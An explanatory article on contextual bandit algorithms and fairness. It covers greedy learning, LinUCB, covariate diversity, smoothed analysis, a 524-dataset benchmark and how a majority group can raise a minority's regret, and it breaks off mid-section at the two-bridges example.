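# Exploration, varied data and group disparities in contextual bandits

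## How a bandit learns, and why exploration raised a fairness question

A contextual bandit is a learning system that makes one choice for each person who arrives and then sees the result of that choice only. For example, a news site shows a visitor one headline and records whether the visitor clicks, but it doesn't find out whether another headline would have worked better. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler facing several machines that look alike but pay out at different rates can learn the rates only by playing. Researchers therefore call the options "arms". The "context" is the set of features that describe a person, an arm or both in a given round. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces the problem to the design of medical trials in the 1930s, where the aim was to gather useful data while harming as few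 patients as possible. Today's uses include advertising, web search, pricing and recommendations.

Some applications have higher stakes. In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) point out that a lender gets repayment data only on people who received a loan, and a parole system gets reoffending data only on people it released. In all these settings, the learner has to divide its rounds between exploitation (choosing the arm that looks best on the evidence so far) and exploration (choosing a different arm to learn about it). Exploration helps later people but burdens the present one. Since about 2016, researchers have studied how that burden falls on different groups and when a learner can do without exploration.

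### The linear contextual bandit

Most of the theory uses a single model, the linear contextual bandit. In the version that Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) use in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, T people arrive one at a time, and each round t runs as follows:

1. The learner sees up to K arms. Each arm a comes with a context x, a list of d numbers that may describe the arm, the person or both.
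2. The learner picks one arm.
3. The person receives a reward, which the learner observes. The rewards of the other arms stay hidden.

The expected reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context:

E[reward | x] = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

The weights θ are fixed, unknown and the same for everyone. Suppose θ = (0.5, 0.3), and for the next person one arm has context (0.8, 0.2) and another has (0.3, 0.9). The expected rewards are 0.46 and 0.42, so the first arm is better by 0.04. The learner sees both contexts but has to estimate θ from the noisy rewards of earlier rounds.

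Regret is the standard measure of how well it does. Write x*ₜ for the context of the best available arm in round t and xₜ for the context of the arm the learner chose. Then

R(T) = Σ (θ · x*ₜ − θ · xₜ), summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

Picking the second arm in the example adds 0.04. The formula uses expected rewards, so a good choice with an unlucky outcome adds nothing.

Group regret is the same sum restricted to rounds in which the person belongs to a given group, and for a minority it is usually called minority regret. It is measured separately because even a small total regret can be split very unevenly between groups. Suppose R(T) is 1,000 over a million people, 50,000 of whom belong to a minority. Spread evenly, the loss is 0.001 per person, but if it all falls on the minority, each member loses 0.02 on average, twenty times as much.

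Because θ is shared, one policy (a rule that assigns an arm to every context) is best for everybody. Any gap between groups in this model therefore comes from the learning process. A different kind of gap appears when groups need different choices and the learner cannot tell the groups apart. If nine people in ten do best on one arm and the tenth does best on another, a learner that pools everyone's data and ignores group membership will settle on the majority's arm, and more data will only reinforce that choice. The two problems need different remedies, and researchers do not always distinguish them.

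Some authors give each arm its own weight vector instead of a shared θ. Stacking these vectors end to end and padding the contexts with zeros converts this version into the shared one, but Kannan and colleagues found that a learner that never explores behaves differently in the two versions.

### The greedy algorithm and how it gets stuck

The simplest learner is the greedy algorithm. After each round, it fits an estimate θ̂ by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed rewards. It then picks the arm with the highest predicted reward, θ̂ · x, for the next person. This is ethically appealing because everyone gets the option that looks best at the time.

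It can also settle permanently on the worse arm, even with only two arms and no contexts. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6; otherwise the reward is 0. The learner tries each arm once and from then on picks the one with the higher average reward.

With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A succeeds and B fails, so A's average is 1 and B's is 0. As the learner keeps choosing A, A's average falls towards 0.5 but never reaches 0, because it includes the first success. B's average stays at 0 because nobody receives B again. Each later person's chance of success is 0.1 lower than it would be with B, an expected loss of about 100,000 successes over a million people.

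The learner can also get stuck on A if both arms fail their first trial, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If it breaks the tie by tossing a coin each round, the first arm to succeed keeps the lead forever, and that arm is A with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.45. Across both cases, the greedy learner gets stuck on the worse arm at least 29% of the time.

The reason is that the learner corrects overestimates but not underestimates. It keeps choosing an arm that looks better than it is, and the new data bring the estimate down, but it stops choosing an arm that looks worse than it is, so it gets no data to correct the mistake.

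More initial data does not solve the problem. With ten trials of each arm, the chance that B fails all ten is only about one in ten thousand, but a moderately unlucky start can be enough to mislead the greedy algorithm. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved that the algorithm's probability of failure does not shrink exponentially as the initial sample grows, and that its regret grows in proportion to T. Specialists had believed something similar for decades based on special cases, but these were the first general results. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, found that the algorithm still typically fails when each user makes a short run of choices and so has their own reason to experiment a little. Both papers assume that the learner has no information that distinguishes one person from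 the next, and this assumption matters a great deal.

### LinUCB: adding a margin for uncertainty

The usual remedy is to give credit to arms about which little is known. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced an algorithm called LinUCB that picks the arm with the highest plausible reward. For a single shared weight vector, the score of an arm with context x is

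θ̂ · x + α √(xᵀ A⁻¹ x)

The first term is the estimate, as in the greedy algorithm, and the second is the uncertainty margin. A is a d × d matrix that starts as the identity matrix, and after each round the learner adds x xᵀ for the context it chose. The estimate is θ̂ = A⁻¹b, where b is the running sum of each chosen context multiplied by the reward that followed. Starting from the identity matrix makes this ridge regression, a form of least squares that still gives an answer when data are few. The constant α scales the margin. The formula in Li and colleagues' paper gives an α of about 2.4 for 95% confidence, although they note that a smaller value may yield more reward in practice.

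Suppose the learner has chosen the context (1, 0) a hundred times and the context (0, 1) four times. The matrix A then has 101 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the margin is α/√101, or about 0.10α, for the familiar context and α/√5, or about 0.45α, for the rare one. The margin depends on how much data the learner has in the direction of the particular context, so even a million rounds of one kind of choice would not narrow the margin for an unrelated kind.

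The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of observations because random errors partly cancel when averaged. The average of n independent rewards typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the error. For bandits without contexts, Slivkins uses the margin √(2 log T / n). The log T factor makes the margin wide enough that it almost certainly covers the true mean of every arm in every round.

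When the learner applies that rule to arms A and B with T = 1,000,000, B has an average reward of 0 and a margin of about 5.3 after its one failed trial. Rewards cannot exceed 1, so a margin that large rules out no possible average for B, and the learner soon tries B again.

This rule limits how often the learner picks A. B's score is at least its true mean of 0.6. A's score is at most 0.5 plus twice A's margin, because A's average may exceed its true mean by one margin and the rule then adds another. The learner can therefore pick A only while twice the margin is at least 0.1, which stops being true after about 11,000 trials of A. So at most about 11,000 of the million people receive the worse arm, and regret stays below roughly 1,100, compared with 100,000 for a greedy learner stuck on A.

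Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on a log of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, where it drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context. The advantage was larger when data were scarce.

### What the growth rates mean

Theorems about bandits usually state how fast regret grows with T and leave out constant factors. With every constant set to 1, the three rates that matter most look like this:

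| Regret grows as | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 | Average loss per person at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log T | 14 | 18 | 0.000014 |
| √T | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| T | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1 |

If the total loss grows in proportion to T, the average person is no better off late in the process than early on. Under either of the other rates, the average loss per person falls towards zero.

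How fast a good algorithm's regret must grow depends on whether the bound is for one fixed problem or for all problems. For a fixed pair of arms, the best achievable regret is of order log T divided by the gap between their mean rewards. That bound becomes useless as the gap approaches zero. Telling two arms apart takes on the order of 1/gap² trials, so with a gap of 0.001 a million rounds may pass before the learner can be confident which arm is better. If it has picked the worse arm in half of those rounds, its regret is 500,000 × 0.001 = 500, which is of order √T. Slivkins presents the proof that no algorithm can beat order √T on every problem.

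How a learner explores also affects the rate. Epsilon-greedy, a cruder method than LinUCB, picks an arm at random in a small share of rounds and acts greedily in the rest. Because it keeps trying arms that the data have already ruled out, its standard guarantee is of order T^(2/3). At a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, so the guarantee allows about ten times as much loss. A better algorithm therefore partly answers the ethical worry, but these rates describe only the total loss, not how it is divided among people.

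### Who carries the risk

That question came from outside bandit theory. In February 2016 Microsoft set up a project called *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation*. According to its founding statement, there had been very little public or scientific debate about how automated experiments affect individuals and communities. In a paper that followed in October, *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) argued that experiments on users were not new in computer science, but that systems which run experiments by themselves posed their own risks. They considered the matter urgent because such systems were reaching transport and healthcare, on which large populations depend. Their questions covered the systems' design, the effects on users and the failure of some common safeguards to help.

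In the slides for their talk, Bird and colleagues considered the problem in light of three principles from the ethics of medical research: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Justice, which they glossed as "fair distribution of risk", is the most directly relevant to groups. A low-regret algorithm helps with beneficence, which means keeping the total risk small, but the definition of regret does not address how fairly that risk is distributed.

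Raghavan and colleagues quantified the concern that, as they put it, some individuals or groups may get too much of the downside of exploration without enough of the upside. They used their measure, minority regret, to analyse a stylised case of driving directions in which a majority's presence can leave a minority worse off. Bird and colleagues had already raised fairness concerns in this setting. Raghavan and colleagues also described a conflict between individuals. The person in the current round would prefer the arm that looks best, and the learner chooses a different arm only to benefit people who come later.

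How objectionable this is depends on the stakes. A dull headline wastes a few seconds of a reader's time. In a clinical trial, as Baek and Farias (2021) note in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, the patients who receive the inferior treatment bear the burden of learning for everyone. Kannan and colleagues add the case of parole, where exploration would mean releasing someone the system rates as a high risk for violent crime. That may harm a third party who has no part in the decision.

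A lender that never explores can also harm people. Suppose a lender gains 1 on a repaid loan, loses 4 on a default and gets 0 when it declines. Members of a small group repay with probability 0.9, so a loan to one of them is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average. The lender has no history with the group, and its first loan happens to default. A greedy learner now values such loans at −4 and declines every later applicant from the group. Declined applicants generate no repayment data, so the learner never corrects its estimate, even though nine in ten of them would have repaid. This is unlikely to happen to a group with thousands of past loans, so the risk falls mainly on groups about which the lender has few records. Economists have since found the same problem in models of hiring.

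Kannan and colleagues call the general outcome a "catastrophic failure to learn" and cite predictive policing, where critics have blamed a lack of exploration for unfair results. Police record crime where an algorithm sends them, so if it wrongly rates an area as low-crime, there will be few records to contradict the rating. A review of medical research, *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022), describes the same dilemma: exploration may burden some subgroups more than others, but a strict duty to give each patient the treatment that looks best slows learning and produces another kind of unfairness.

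Many systems do not explore deliberately, often for reasons that have little to do with ethics. Exploration costs money in the short term, complicates the software and needs the support of managers who may care more about this quarter's results. Users who choose for themselves also have little reason to try an option that looks worse. Many organisations therefore already run something close to the greedy algorithm, so its failures matter in practice.

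The dilemma would mostly disappear if a learner could pick the arm that looks best for each person and still collect the data it needs. The example of arms A and B shows that it can't do this when everyone looks alike to it. But real people differ, and *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, cited two new papers that gave conditions under which a linear learner doesn't need to explore at all.

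## Learning without exploring when people vary (2017 and early 2018)

The first proof came from research on medical decisions. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) asked when a greedy learner would succeed. Goldenshluger and Zeevi, who had worked out how slowly regret can grow in this setting, had written in 2013 that they could not prove the greedy rule does equally well.

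Suppose a clinic has two drugs, and current evidence suggests that the first works better for older patients and the second for younger ones. If the clinic always prescribes the drug that looks best for each patient, it still collects data on both drugs without prescribing either one just to learn about it, because patients of both kinds keep arriving. The hard part is proving that this continues whatever the clinic currently believes, even if those beliefs are wrong.

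### Covariate diversity

In Bastani and colleagues' model, each of the two arms has its own unknown weights, θ₁ and θ₂, instead of sharing a single θ. Each person brings one context X, a list of d numbers that applies to both arms, and the expected reward of arm i is θᵢ · X. People are independent draws from one fixed population.

A greedy learner picks arm 1 when θ̂₁ · X is larger than θ̂₂ · X, which is the same as (θ̂₁ − θ̂₂) · X > 0. Its current estimates therefore cut the population in two with a flat boundary through the origin. People on one side get arm 1 and people on the other side get arm 2. Covariate diversity is a condition on every possible cut. There must be a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u,

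λ_min( E[ X Xᵀ · 1{u · X ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀

The indicator 1{u · X ≥ 0} equals 1 for people on the chosen side of the cut and 0 for everyone else. X Xᵀ is the same kind of d × d matrix that LinUCB adds up, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the averaged matrix. This eigenvalue is the lowest value, over all directions v of length 1, of the average of (v · X)², with people on the other side of the cut counted as 0. So the condition means that, wherever the estimates place the cut, the people on each side differ enough to give information about every component of the weights for that side's arm.

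A context made of d independent standard normal numbers passes this test. Each number has a mean square of 1, and the product of two different numbers averages 0, so E[X Xᵀ] is the identity matrix I. The contexts X and −X are equally likely and give the same matrix X Xᵀ, but they lie on opposite sides of any cut. Each side therefore contributes exactly half of the total:

E[ X Xᵀ · 1{u · X ≥ 0} ] = ½ I

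The eigenvalues are all 1/2 (or all 1 if u is zero, since everyone then counts), so the condition holds with λ₀ = 1/2. The theorem also requires contexts of limited size, so the normal distribution must be cut off at some large radius, which makes λ₀ slightly less than 1/2. Uniform distributions over a region around the origin also qualify, as do features that take the values +1 and −1 at random.

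Many ordinary models violate the condition, however. Statisticians usually include a constant feature that equals 1 for everybody, so that an arm can be better or worse for everyone. If u has −1 in the constant's position and 0 elsewhere, then u · X = −1 for every person, so nobody is on the chosen side and the matrix is zero. The earlier example of arms A and B, where the greedy learner got stuck, is the extreme case because the constant is its only feature. A 0/1 feature for group membership violates the condition in a similar way.

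### Why regret grows only logarithmically

The second condition limits the number of close calls. The margin condition requires a constant C₀ such that, for every κ > 0,

P( 0 < |(θ₁ − θ₂) · X| ≤ κ ) ≤ C₀ κ

This means that the share of people for whom the two arms differ by κ or less is at most C₀κ. With standard normal contexts and a difference θ₁ − θ₂ of length 1, the gap between the arms is also standard normal, and C₀ is about 0.8. The arms then differ by 0.01 or less for at most 0.8% of people.

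With two arms and both conditions in place, Bastani and colleagues proved that the greedy algorithm's expected regret is of order log T. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever the current estimates are, covariate diversity guarantees that each arm looks best to at least a fixed share of people. If no context is longer than x_max, that share is at least λ₀/x_max².
2. The people who receive each arm also vary in every direction. With high probability, the smallest eigenvalue of each arm's data matrix is at least λ₀t/4 after t rounds, so it grows in proportion to t.
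3. The errors in θ̂₁ and θ̂₂ therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√t.
4. The learner picks the wrong arm only when the true gap is smaller than its error. By the margin condition this has a probability of order 1/√t, and the mistake costs at most an amount of order 1/√t. The expected loss in round t is the product, which is of order 1/t.

Summing 1/t over all rounds gives roughly log T. Goldenshluger and Zeevi had already shown that no algorithm can beat that rate in this setting, so deliberate exploration could improve only the constant. The constant in the bound still matters because it contains a factor of 1/λ₀², so halving the population's diversity quadruples it. Without the margin condition, the greedy algorithm still learns, but its regret may grow as fast as √T.

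This result also limits how much regret a minority can incur. No round has negative regret, so a group's regret cannot exceed the total, which grows only logarithmically. This protection does not extend to groups that need different choices if the learner cannot tell them apart.

The restriction to two arms also matters. With three arms, the estimate for the third may lie exactly halfway between the other two. Its predicted reward is then the average of theirs for every person, so it is never the highest, and the learner stops collecting data on it however varied the population is. For more than two arms, or without covariate diversity, Bastani and colleagues could prove only that greedy learning succeeds with some probability. Their lower bound on that probability rises with more initial data, less noise in the rewards and larger gaps between good and bad arms, and falls as the number of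 arms grows.

### Greedy-First: exploring only when greedy learning fails

An organisation rarely knows in advance whether its population is diverse enough, so Bastani and colleagues proposed Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts out greedy and keeps checking the data it collects. For each arm, it adds up X Xᵀ over the people who received that arm and computes the smallest eigenvalue, which measures how much data there is in the direction where the arm has the least data. After an initial t₀ rounds, it compares the lowest of these values with λ₀t/4, the growth that the proof relies on. If any arm's value is below this threshold, Greedy-First switches permanently to the OLS Bandit, which forces some trials of every arm.

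Suppose λ₀ = 0.2 and 1,000 people have arrived, so the threshold is 50. If the data from people who received arm 1 total 300 in one direction but only 12 in another, the smallest eigenvalue is 12, which is below the threshold, and the learner starts to explore. It does so even though arm 1 has had hundreds of trials, because nearly all of them gave it the same information. When λ₀ is unknown, Bastani and colleagues suggest estimating it from the first t₀ rounds.

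Greedy-First has regret of order log T with any number of arms, even without covariate diversity. It still needs a milder assumption, that every arm is either clearly best for some varied set of people or clearly worse than another arm for everyone. With two arms and a diverse population, lengthening t₀ can make the probability that Greedy-First ever explores arbitrarily small.

An awkward feature of the test is that an arm that is worse for everyone always sets it off, because a learner that is doing well stops using such an arm and so stops gathering data on it. Bastani and colleagues see some benefit in this, since the alarm identifies a particular arm about which little is known, and a person can then decide whether to test it further or drop it. In a clinic, exploring a particular treatment would then be an explicit decision.

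They tested the idea in simulations with two arms, three features and 10,000 people, repeating each simulation 1,000 times with new weights. When the contexts satisfied covariate diversity, the plain greedy algorithm had the lowest regret, ahead of the OLS Bandit, two versions of Thompson sampling (a randomised method), and a relative of LinUCB. Greedy-First matched it and did not switch in any of the 1,000 runs.

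They then added a constant feature, which destroys covariate diversity. The greedy algorithm's average regret grew in proportion to T, and Greedy-First had the lowest regret. Yet Greedy-First switched to exploration in only 69 of 1,000 runs under one way of drawing the weights and 139 under another. Greedy learning was therefore adequate in most runs, and a small number of bad failures drove up its average regret. An algorithm that always explores incurs regret from exploring in every run, whereas Greedy-First mostly incurs it after greedy learning has gone wrong.

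### Four medical datasets

Bastani and colleagues also replayed four health datasets as bandit problems and averaged the results over 100 random orderings of the patients. The learner received a reward of 1 for choosing the correct category or dose for a patient and 0 otherwise.

| Dataset | Features | Arms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG recordings | 14 | 2 | Greedy and Greedy-First did best |
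| Eye movements | 27 | 3 | Greedy and Greedy-First did best |
| Cardiotocography (fetal heart monitoring) | 35 | 3 | Greedy got stuck; Greedy-First did best |
| Warfarin dosing | 93 | 3 | Greedy did best, followed by Greedy-First |

The warfarin result is the most troubling of the four for fairness. Warfarin is a blood thinner, and a high dose is right for only a very small number of patients. The greedy learner never gave anyone the high dose, yet it had the lowest total regret, because over so short a series, learning who needs the high dose causes more mistakes among other patients than it prevents. Greedy-First began to explore because the high-dose arm had too little data, and it ended up with higher total regret.

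The greedy algorithm gave the wrong dose to every patient who needed a high one, but this group was so small that the errors barely lowered the total reward. Bastani and colleagues point out that the exploring algorithms would overtake the greedy one with a longer series of patients, and that the greedy one would also do badly if mistakes harmed high-dose patients more than they harmed others. An incorrect dose of a blood thinner can be dangerous, so a reward that treats all mistakes as equal overstates how well the greedy algorithm performs.

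### Small noise against an adversary

The proof for two arms assumes a steady stream of people from one population. Kannan and colleagues replaced that assumption with a much weaker one. In their model, an adversary who knows everything that has happened so far picks a separate context for each arm in every round, each of length at most 1. Independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ then shifts every number in every context. The learner observes the shifted numbers and the reward depends on them, so the noise represents small real differences among people, not errors in measuring them.

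This approach, called smoothed analysis, comes from Spielman and Teng's work on why the simplex algorithm, a standard optimisation method, usually runs fast even though people can construct inputs that make it slow. If slight random changes remove a bad case, that case is unlikely to arise in practice. Kannan and colleagues applied the same reasoning to cases where greedy learning gets stuck.

Covariate diversity helps little here. Suppose the learner's estimate θ̂ has length 1, the adversary sets arm 2's predicted reward 0.5 below arm 1's, and the perturbation size σ is 0.05. The noise then reverses the order about once in a trillion rounds, so the learner almost never tries arm 2. This does no harm when all arms share a single θ, because each trial of arm 1 gives information about the same θ that determines arm 2's reward.

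The remaining step is to show that the data from the chosen arms are varied enough. The learner observes rewards only for contexts it selected, and it selected them because their predicted rewards were high. If selection removed the variation, θ̂ might stop improving.

To see why it doesn't, we can hold the rival arms' contexts fixed. The algorithm then picks an arm when its noise e satisfies θ̂ · e ≥ b, where b is the threshold at which the arm's predicted reward matches the best rival's. We can rotate the axes so that the first one points along θ̂. Normal noise has the same distribution after any rotation, and its coordinates stay independent, so the selection rule restricts only the first coordinate. The noise in the other d − 1 directions keeps its full variance of σ².

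In the first direction the learner sees only values above a cut-off, which reduces the variance. A cut-off at 0 leaves 36% of it, one at 2σ leaves 11%, and one at 3σ leaves 7%. A very high cut-off would leave almost none, but the learner seldom chooses an arm that needs such an extreme draw. Kannan and colleagues proved that these rounds are too rare to spoil the data. The selected contexts keep a variance of order σ²/log T in every direction, even though the adversary chose where to centre them.

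The regret bound follows from two further facts. First, the error in θ̂ after t rounds is at most of order √d/(σ²√t), leaving out logarithms. Second, the learner picks a worse arm only if it has overrated that arm, underrated the best one or both, so the loss in a round is at most about twice its largest prediction error. Adding 1/√t over T rounds gives about 2√T. With high probability, then, total regret is at most of order

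√(Td) / σ²

again leaving out logarithms. The learner needs no initial data, and any number of arms is allowed.

This bound grows with T at the same rate as the best guarantee that holds for every problem, but it is weak when perturbations are small. With every constant and logarithm set to 1, d = 10 and σ = 0.05, the bound for a million people is about 1.3 million. That is more than one unit of reward per person, so it guarantees nothing when contexts and weights have length about 1. For 100 million people the bound is about 12.6 million, or 0.13 per person. Halving σ quadruples both bounds. These are upper limits, and actual losses may be far smaller. Raghavan and colleagues later showed that, with perturbed contexts, greedy learning nearly matches every other algorithm.

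### Why separate weights need a warm start

The result changes if each arm has its own weights, as in Bastani and colleagues' model. Data on arm 1 then don't help estimate θ₂. An arm that looks bad isn't chosen, and small noise in the contexts may be too weak to change that. Stacking the weight vectors into one doesn't help, because the contexts must then be padded with zeros. The noise doesn't affect those zeros, so the contexts no longer vary in every direction. Covariate diversity avoids the problem by guaranteeing every arm a fixed share of the population, whatever the estimates are.

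Kannan and colleagues use a "warm start", collecting n observations of each arm before greedy learning begins. This makes the initial estimates accurate enough for the noise to provide the remaining exploration. They prove that when an arm is the best in a round, there is typically at least a one-in-twenty chance that it is best by a margin of order σ/√(log T) times the length of its weight vector. If the estimates are more accurate than that margin, the learner will choose the arm in those rounds. An arm that is often best therefore keeps being chosen, and its estimate keeps improving. An arm that is rarely best may stay poorly estimated, but this adds little to total regret.

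With k arms and a large enough warm start, regret is at most of order √(Tkd)/σ², apart from logarithms. The warm start requires n observations per arm, where n does not depend on T. Algorithms that explore first and exploit afterwards, by contrast, normally need an exploration phase that grows as a power of T. But n grows in proportion to 1/σ¹², and at σ = 0.1 that factor alone is a trillion observations per arm. The theorem therefore shows that a fixed amount of initial data suffices in principle, but its formula for n is not usable for planning a trial.

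A simple example shows why some warm start is unavoidable. There is one feature, and both arms have a true weight of 1. Arm 1's contexts are centred on 1 and arm 2's on 1 − 1/√n, so arm 1 is better by 1/√n on average. Let n = 100, so that the centres are 1 and 0.9, and let σ = 0.003. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, 100 observations leave each estimated weight off by about 0.1.

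Suppose bad luck puts arm 1's estimate at 0.8 and arm 2's at 1.1. The predicted rewards are 0.8 and 0.99, so the learner chooses arm 2. More trials bring arm 2's estimate down to its true value of 1 and its prediction to 0.9, which is still above 0.8. Noise of 0.003 is too small to close the gap of 0.1, so the learner never tries arm 1 again. Each person loses about 0.1, or 100,000 over a million people.

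Kannan and colleagues proved that failures of this kind happen with some fixed positive probability. Unless the warm start grows as a power of 1/σ, greedy regret on some problems grows in proportion to T, for any T below about e^(1/σ). This happens even without the adversary, because the contexts in the example come from the same two distributions in every round. A second example, with weights of 10ε and 8ε for a small number ε, shows that the warm start must also grow as the weights shrink, because smaller differences in reward take more data to detect.

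The lender that turned away a whole group after one default lacked a warm start for that group, meaning an initial set of observations. The early borrowers or patients who supply those observations bear the burden of exploration, even if the system never explores again.

### A benchmark of 524 datasets

Both proofs assume that rewards are linear and that people vary in a convenient way. *Practical Evaluation and Optimization of Contextual Bandit Algorithms* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) was the first large test of how greedy learning does on existing data. It used 524 classification datasets from the public platform OpenML, including medical records, gene expression, text and sensor readings. Each example has features and a correct label. The algorithm received the features, picked a label and then received feedback only on whether that label was correct, which turns the task into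 a contextual bandit.

On more than 400 of the 524 datasets, none of the other main methods did significantly better than a version of greedy learning that also estimated outcomes for the labels it had not picked. Bastani and colleagues later cited this result as showing that greedy learning outperformed a wide range of algorithms on over 400 datasets. The original finding is weaker because it includes draws. Draws were also easy to get, because 364 of the datasets had no more than 1,000 examples and 403 offered only two choices.

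In direct comparisons with settings tuned for each dataset, greedy learning significantly beat epsilon-greedy on 114 more datasets than it lost on. Cover-NU, which explores only among the choices that several competing policies recommend, beat greedy learning on 10 more datasets than it lost on. Exploration was therefore usually worthwhile only when it was selective. On a few of the larger and harder datasets, bagging did best. It trains several policies on different random samples of the data and explores where they disagree.

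In a later version of the paper, Bietti and colleagues added RegCB, a method similar to LinUCB. On the 43 test datasets with at least 10,000 examples, RegCB led greedy learning by a net 3 wins, while greedy learning led epsilon-greedy by a net 34, so small samples alone do not explain greedy learning's success. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, ran a simplified version of the benchmark with AdaCB, an algorithm designed to explore less when one choice is clearly better than the others. AdaCB typically did better than its rivals on the problems where exploration is hardest.

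The benchmark supports the theorems only indirectly. Bietti and colleagues suggested that varied contexts explain why greedy learning did so well, but they did not check whether each dataset met the mathematical conditions. They also noted that randomness in how their software updates its estimates may have provided some exploration. Unlike many real populations, their datasets don't change over time. They scored each method by its overall error rate, which would not reveal a case like that of the high-dose warfarin patients.

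They also found that a greedy learner's records gave poor estimates of how well a policy of choosing at random would have done, because the records contained so few examples of the choices the learner had rejected. Epsilon-greedy's records gave much better estimates. An organisation that wants to check afterwards whether a different policy would have served some group better may therefore need some random exploration, even if its learner could have done without it.

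## A majority that makes a minority worse off (2018)

Raghavan and colleagues proved that a small group can be worse off when it shares a learner with a large one, even though the learner then has far more data. In their example, LinUCB serves a minority almost perfectly when it runs on the minority alone, but serves the same people worse when a majority is added. One policy is best for everybody in the example, so the harm comes entirely from the way the algorithm explores.

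### Measuring one group's effect on another

The setting is the linear contextual bandit with a single shared θ. Each arriving person belongs to the majority with some fixed probability and otherwise to the minority, and the learner observes which. The groups differ only in their members' contexts.

Economists use the word "externality" for a side effect that one party has on another. Raghavan and colleagues define the group externality by comparing two runs of the same algorithm:

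group externality = minority regret when the algorithm runs on the minority alone − minority regret when it runs on everyone

A negative externality means that the majority's presence makes the minority worse off. If the minority loses 10 units of reward on its own and 40 in the full population, the externality is −30. Raghavan and colleagues usually compare the two losses by their ratio, which is four in this example.

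### The two bridges

A navigation service directs drivers from three starting points to one destination, and every route crosses one of two bridges. Everyone in the majority starts at A. Most of the minority start at C, and a few start at B.

| Starting point | Group | Bridges within reach | Share of all drivers | Expected number in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Majority | Top only | 95% | 950,000 |
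| C | Minority | Bottom only | 4.75% | 47,500 |
| B | Minority | Top and bottom | 0.25% | 2,500 |

The minority makes up 5% of drivers, and 5% of the minority start at B, which gives the 0.25%.

The service does not know which bridge is better. Suppose the reward is 1 when a driver arrives on time and 0 otherwise. One bridge gets drivers there on time with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/2 − ε, where ε = 1/√T. For a million drivers, ε is 0.001, so the service has to tell a 50% chance from a 49.9% chance.

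In the linear model, the top bridge has context (1, 0), the bottom bridge has context (0, 1), and θ lists the two probabilities. A driver at A has no real choice, because both arms have context (1, 0). This is a "sleeping bandits" problem, in which some arms are unavailable in some rounds.

The better bridge is better for everyone who can reach it. Drivers at A and C can reach only one bridge, so they never incur regret. All the regret therefore falls on the B drivers, and minority regret equals total regret.

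### What LinUCB does with a million drivers

With these contexts, LinUCB's score for a bridge takes a simple form:

average reward on the bridge + f / √n

Here n is the number of drivers who have crossed the bridge and f is a factor that sets the width of the margin. Raghavan and colleagues assume that f is at least 2√(log T), which is about 7.4 for a million drivers. LinUCB has access to each driver's group but doesn't use it.

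Suppose the top bridge is better. By the end of a run on everyone, about 950,000 majority drivers have crossed it, so its margin is 7.4/√950,000, or about 0.008. Only about 47,500 drivers from C have crossed the bottom bridge, so its margin is about 0.034. If LinUCB runs on the minority alone, only the B drivers can use the top bridge. Even if all 2,500 of them do, its margin is about 0.149.

| Run | Score of the top bridge | Score of the bottom bridge | Where LinUCB sends B drivers |
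|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.500 + 0.008 = 0.508 | 0.499 + 0.034 = 0.533 | Bottom |
| Minority alone | 0.500 + 0.149 = 0.649 | 0.499 + 0.034 = 0.533 | Top |

The margins determine the choice in both runs because they differ by at least 0.026, while the bridges themselves differ by 0.001. Random error in the averages is also too small to matter, since the average for the bottom bridge is typically off by about 0.002. Earlier in the run all the margins are wider, but they stay in roughly the same proportion because each starting point supplies a constant share of the traffic. Baek and Farias note that B drivers end up on whichever bridge has had fewer crossings.

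The majority therefore harms the B drivers by crossing the top bridge so often. Its traffic gives LinUCB plenty of data on the top bridge, so LinUCB sends the B drivers over the bottom one to explore it. The service gains almost nothing from this, because adding 2,500 drivers to the 47,500 who had to use the bottom bridge anyway reduces the typical error in that bridge's average by only about 2.5%.

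With a gap this small, the result depends mainly on which bridge carries more traffic, not on the exact percentages in the example. LinUCB sends nearly all B drivers to the bottom bridge whenever more than about half of all drivers start at A.

### The same majority can help

If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the bottom bridge is the better one, LinUCB still sends B drivers to the bottom when it runs on everyone and to the top when it runs on the minority alone. The majority's presence now makes B drivers better off.

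| | Top bridge better | Bottom bridge better |
|---|---|---|
| Minority regret, LinUCB run on everyone | About 2.5 | About 0 |
| Minority regret, LinUCB run on the minority alone | About 0 | About 2.5 |
| Group externality | About −2.5 | About +2.5 |

The 2.5 comes from 2,500 drivers losing 0.001 each. Raghavan and colleagues proved the general result for any T. When the top bridge is better, LinUCB's expected minority regret stays below a constant if it runs on the minority alone, but grows at least in proportion to √T if it runs on everyone. When the bottom bridge is better, the two bounds are swapped.

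To see why the regret stays constant in the favourable cases, take LinUCB on the minority alone with the top bridge better:

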